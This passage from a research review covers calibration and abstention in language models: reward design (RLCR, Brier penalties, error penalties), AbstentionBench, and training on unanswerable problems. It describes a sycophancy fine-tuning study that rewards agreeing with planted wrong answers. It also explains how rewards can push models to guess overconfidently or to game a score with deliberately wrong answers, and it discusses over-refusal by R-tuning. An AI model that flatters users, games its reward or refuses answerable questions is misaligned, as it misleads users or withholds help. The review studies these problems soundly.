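| Log loss on answers only | 60.0 | 4.5 | 72.8 | 4.2 |
| Log loss on questions and answers, with the calibration term | 77.9 | 8.3 | 72.2 | 7.5 |

The best-calibrated version therefore had no calibration-aware term. Briefly training with log loss again on questions with right answers was enough, as the theory of proper scoring rules would suggest. However, this version did not always beat temperature scaling, which had a slightly lower ECE on ARC-Challenge for two of the four models.

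The 20-point rise in accuracy in the last row is suspicious, because training on 3,000 questions should not teach a model that much about medicine and 57 academic subjects. Accuracy on ARC-Challenge was also no higher than with the simpler version. Some test questions may have closely resembled training questions.

Xiao and colleagues explain the higher ECE in that row with a threshold, the best accuracy that a perfectly calibrated model can reach. They argue that models below the threshold can become calibrated without losing accuracy, but models above it can't. However, their bounds assume a model that can represent any distribution. Such a model could give every right answer with 100% confidence, making it perfectly calibrated at 100% accuracy. No model could then be above the threshold, and overfitting is a simpler explanation for the higher ECE.

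This method repairs a model that preference tuning has already made overconfident. The researchers chose this approach because developers often have only the final model. A developer who controls the whole process could mix the same questions into preference tuning, which might prevent some of the damage. The repair didn't noticeably undo the benefits of preference tuning. For example, when judges compared the Llama model's replies with GPT-4o's, they preferred the Llama model's 22.6% of the time after the repair and 21.4% before it.

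### Does rewarding agreement damage calibration?

People often prefer replies that agree with them, so preference tuning can make a model sycophantic, meaning that it endorses a user's mistaken belief. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) tested whether becoming sycophantic also distorts a model's probabilities. It used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B on questions with a wrong answer planted in the prompt. The model earned 1 point for agreeing with the planted answer, lost 1 for contradicting it, and earned up to half a point more for confident wording.

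On 1,000 MMLU questions, ECE was 9.7% for the original model, 9.9% after ordinary fine-tuning on trivia, and 10.3% after the sycophancy training. The ECE after sycophancy training was not significantly higher than the original model's (p = 0.38) or the ECE after ordinary fine-tuning (p = 0.41). The experiment therefore did not show the "collapse" in the paper's title, which Sahoo expects from stronger training.

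The result doesn't show that sycophancy is harmless either. The 95% interval for the final ECE ran from 8.2% to 13.5%, so the test could have missed an increase of a few points. Before training, the model had corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled cases, and 750 steps may have been too few to change that. The MMLU questions also didn't include a user's opinion, and a model could learn to defer to users without its probabilities changing on such questions.

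### Abstention after each stage

Refusals follow a different pattern from answer probabilities. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains over 35,000 questions, drawn from 20 datasets, that a model should not answer directly. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, and some leave out necessary information. One asks how much medicine to give a dog at a dose of 5 milligrams per kilogram but omits the dog's weight. A language model judged whether the tested model had abstained in each reply, and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

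The researchers then tested Tülu 3, a series of models whose developers published the weights after every stage of training. Instruction tuning and then DPO mostly increased the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained, compared with the Llama 3.1 8B base model. The exception was questions with missing context, where abstention dropped sharply during instruction tuning, possibly because the training data contained few such questions. The last stage, reinforcement learning on maths problems and checkable instructions, reduced abstention. The 70-billion-parameter versions showed the same pattern.

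The training stages that make assistants overconfident in multiple-choice answers can also make them decline to answer more often. Both can happen because training examples can directly teach a model when "I don't know" is the usual reply, even while the probabilities it assigns to its answers become less accurate.

Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two reasoning models with the assistants they were built from. Reasoning training lowered abstention by 24% on average, even on maths and science questions. Raising one reasoning model's budget for reasoning from 512 to 4,096 tokens improved its accuracy but left abstention unchanged or made it worse. The written reasoning often expressed doubt that was missing from the final answer.

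This second comparison is weaker evidence against reinforcement learning than the Tülu results. Both reasoning models, a distilled version of DeepSeek R1 and s1.1, were trained by supervised fine-tuning on another model's solutions. They may have learned to always finish with an answer by imitating those solutions, without any reward for doing so.

### Why right-or-wrong rewards favor guessing

Reinforcement learning on checkable problems usually gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If a model has a 10% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.1 points on average and abstaining earns 0. Training with this reward therefore discourages abstaining on any question the model has some chance of getting right.

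The same reward also pushes the model's probabilities to extremes. Suppose that on a certain kind of question, answer A is right 70% of the time and B is right the rest. If the model answers A with probability *q*, its expected reward is

$$0.7q + 0.3(1-q) = 0.3 + 0.4q$$

This is highest at *q* = 1, where the model always answers A, whereas log loss would be lowest at *q* = 0.7.

Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks give developers the same incentive. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know", and the other gives partial credit at most. A model that guesses when unsure will outscore an otherwise identical model that says "I don't know", so a company competing on these scores has a reason to prefer the one that guesses.

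A penalty for errors changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs *c* points, a model that is right with probability *p* should answer only when

$$p - c(1-p) > 0, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold *t*, setting the penalty for a wrong answer at *t*/(1 − *t*), and stating both in the instructions. A penalty of 1 point makes answering worthwhile above 50% confidence, 3 points above 75%, and 9 points above 90%. If the threshold is hidden, whether a cautious or a bold model scores higher depends on the penalty. If it is stated, the same model can do best under every penalty by answering only when its confidence exceeds the threshold.

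Rewarding abstention has a similar effect. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one earns 0 and "I don't know" earns *r*. Answering then has the higher expected score only when the probability of being right, *p*, exceeds *r*. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tested such rewards in reinforcement learning. Moderate values of *r* substantially reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, especially in larger models.

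### Subtracting a Brier penalty

A reward for abstention fixes one threshold during training. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, instead had the model state a confidence *q* with each answer and subtracted a Brier penalty from the usual reward. They call the method RLCR. With *y* = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = y - (q-y)^2$$

If the answer is right with probability *p*, the expected reward is

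$$p - \bigl[p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\bigr] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The last term is zero when *q* = *p*, so the expected reward for an answer is highest, at *p*², when the model states the true probability. Because *p*² rises with *p*, the model maximizes its expected reward by also choosing the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 70% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.49 if the stated probability is 70%, and 0.40 if it is 100%. For an answer with a 30% chance, the expected reward is at most 0.09.

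Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier penalty alone, a model could give a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence and lose nothing, while an honest answer with 70% confidence would lose 0.21 on average. With the full reward, the deliberately wrong answer still earns 0, but an answer with probability *p* of being right, given with confidence *p*, earns *p*² on average. This is more than 0 whenever the answer has a chance of being right.

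Replacing the Brier penalty with log loss would bring the problem back, because log loss has no upper limit. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, would earn an average reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn 0, so it would be the better choice whenever the best available answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. Damani and colleagues prove that any bounded proper scoring rule can work.

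This reward may give the model less incentive to improve on its hardest questions. Under the formula, raising *p* from 10% to 20% adds only 0.03 to this reward, compared with 0.1 to the ordinary one.

### What the calibration reward achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. Each question came with several paragraphs, and the researchers removed one or both of the relevant ones from two thirds of the examples. They then tested the model on HotpotQA and six other datasets covering trivia, science, maths and common sense. The separate confidence model in the table is a second 7-billion-parameter network, trained to predict whether the first one's answers are right.

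| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy (%) | HotpotQA: ECE (%) | HotpotQA: AUROC | Other datasets: accuracy (%) | Other datasets: ECE (%) | Other datasets: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7 | 53 | 0.54 | 53.3 | 40 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0 | 37 | 0.50 | 53.9 | 46 | 0.50 |
| The same, with a separate confidence model | 63.0 | 7 | 0.66 | 53.9 | 24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1 | 3 | 0.69 | 56.2 | 21 | 0.68 |

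After training with the ordinary reward, the model apparently stated a confidence near 100% for every answer, which would explain its measured ECE of 37% at 63% accuracy and its AUROC of 0.50. Ordinary reinforcement learning did not make a good estimate worse here, because the original model's stated confidence was already almost useless. On HotpotQA, it lowered ECE because accuracy rose towards the model's high confidence.

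RLCR lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by about one point and greatly improved calibration. Its ECE of 3% overstates how useful its confidence estimates are. Its Brier score was 0.21, compared with 0.235 for a model with the same accuracy that always gave 62.1% confidence. The rise in AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69 is better evidence that the model's confidence became informative.

RLCR's reward improved calibration more than the written analysis of uncertainty that the method also asks for. Asking the ordinary model for the same analysis lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 37% to 34%. Without the analysis, the RLCR model still had an ECE of 9%, and its replies were less than half as long.

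Results after training on maths were similar but less clear. On maths tests, ECE was 26% with the ordinary reward and 10% with RLCR, at almost the same accuracy, and the separate confidence model also reached 10%. A short round of supervised fine-tuning on examples of uncertainty analysis before RLCR lowered ECE on other subjects from 25% to 18%, but also lowered accuracy from 50.9% to 43.8%. The researchers think the supervised examples may have caused forgetting.

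Even the best expected calibration error on unfamiliar subjects was around 20%. When Damani and colleagues sampled several replies to the same question, the model's total confidence in conflicting answers often exceeded 100%.

### Attempts in 2026 to improve on it

The theorem behind RLCR describes the best possible behavior, but training may not reach it. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) argues that the gradients for accuracy and calibration conflict. A conflict can arise in GRPO, a common training algorithm that samples several replies to a question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Suppose it samples four correct replies, three with a stated confidence of 90% and one with 20%. The RLCR reward is 0.99 for each of the first three and 0.36 for the last. The last reward is below average, so training makes that whole reply less likely,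 including its correct reasoning.

Ma and colleagues therefore separate the training signals for reasoning and confidence. On maths and coding tests, their method matched the accuracy of ordinary GRPO and had the best calibration of the methods they compared.

A narrow range of stated confidence is another obstacle. If a model nearly always outputs 95% or 100%, training can rarely reward 40% where that would be accurate. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) addresses this with a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. This round takes its confidence targets from the model's own sampled attempts and doesn't train on the text of wrong solutions. Across 16 benchmarks, it improved calibration and discrimination with several kinds of calibration reward.

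*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reads confidence from the network in a form that has a direct gradient, instead of asking the model to state a number. A stated number is randomly sampled as text, so the calibration loss can train the model only through a reward for the whole reply, and in practice the model uses only a few values. The paper's method had the best accuracy and calibration in its maths and coding tests. *RL-ARC* (2026) has the model state its confidence in both its reasoning and its final answer, and uses both in a Brier-based reward.

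*Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) uses the model's uncertainty to adjust how much each sampled reply counts in training. It argues that comparing replies by reward alone, as GRPO does, doesn't reliably teach a model to be more confident in right answers than in wrong ones. This goal is discrimination, although the paper calls it calibration. The method improved accuracy and confidence together in maths models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

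### Unanswerable problems in reinforcement learning

Developers can also keep the right-or-wrong reward and change the problems. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models on about 40,000 competition maths problems. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. After ordinary training, the models almost never gave this reply to unanswerable problems. On one set of these problems, the refusal rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 30% to 8%.

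The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions. Another model, o3-mini, had written these by, for example, deleting a necessary number or adding a contradiction. Only a refusal earned the point on these problems. The table shows average results on three sets of unanswerable questions and five sets of ordinary maths problems.

| Model | Refusals on unanswerable questions, ordinary training → with 10% unanswerable (%) | Accuracy on ordinary maths, ordinary training → with 10% unanswerable (%) |
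|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 → 83 | 53 → 50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 6 → 91 | 53 → 50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 → 75 | 34 → 32 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 5 → 13 | 49 → 47 |

The three larger models learned to refuse unanswerable questions but lost 2 to 4 points of accuracy. The smallest model refused most of these questions only when it was given unanswerable versions of 30% of the problems. At 50%, accuracy on ordinary problems fell considerably for several models. Bad labels may explain some of the loss, since a manual check found that about 13% of the problems o3-mini altered were not properly unanswerable.

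Refusals also rose on factual questions unlike anything in the training data, from 9% to 99% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. This is weak evidence that the model recognizes unanswerable questions, because all the factual questions in the test were unanswerable and a model that refused every one would have scored 100%.

The reward itself doesn't teach a model to admit that a problem is too hard for it. Refusing earns a point only if the problem is unanswerable, so a model does best by answering whenever its chance of being right exceeds the chance that the problem has no answer. On a problem that clearly has an answer, a guess with a 5% chance of being right still earns more on average than "I don't know". Training therefore needs to combine unanswerable examples with an error penalty or a calibration reward if the model should also decline problems it probably can't solve.

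### Rewarding "sure" and "unsure"

For factual questions, the consistency of a model's answers can be used to train it to express uncertainty. In *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, An and Xu (2025) had a model answer each training question ten times and say "sure" or "unsure" after each answer. They rewarded "sure" if at least five of the ten answers had the same meaning, and "unsure" if fewer did. They also gave a separate reward for correct answers, which discouraged the model from repeating one wrong answer.

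They trained Llama3-8B-Instruct on Pararel, a set of short factual questions, and compared the result with R-tuning and with reinforcement learning that used one "sure" or "unsure" label per question. The answering and declining scores are the F1 measures used in the earlier tests of R-tuning, with "unsure" counted as a refusal.

| Method | Pararel: answering | Pararel: declining | TriviaQA: answering | TriviaQA: declining | SciQ: answering | SciQ: declining |
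|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-tuning | 78.3 | 79.6 | 47.7 | 51.5 | 32.1 | 51.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, one label per question | 70.9 | 77.3 | 70.5 | 60.2 | 64.4 | 51.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, one label per answer | 83.3 | 67.1 | 82.6 | 62.0 | 74.9 | 53.3 |

R-tuning did well on the questions it was trained for but became far too cautious on the other two datasets. Reinforcement learning avoided most of that over-refusal and declined questions at least about as well. Much of the improvement appeared even with one label per question, so it probably came from keeping the labels up to date by training on the model's own current answers, rather than from the finer reward. On Pararel itself, An and Xu's method was worse than R-tuning at declining. It also still rewards a model for saying "sure" when the model makes the same mistake in most of its ten answers.
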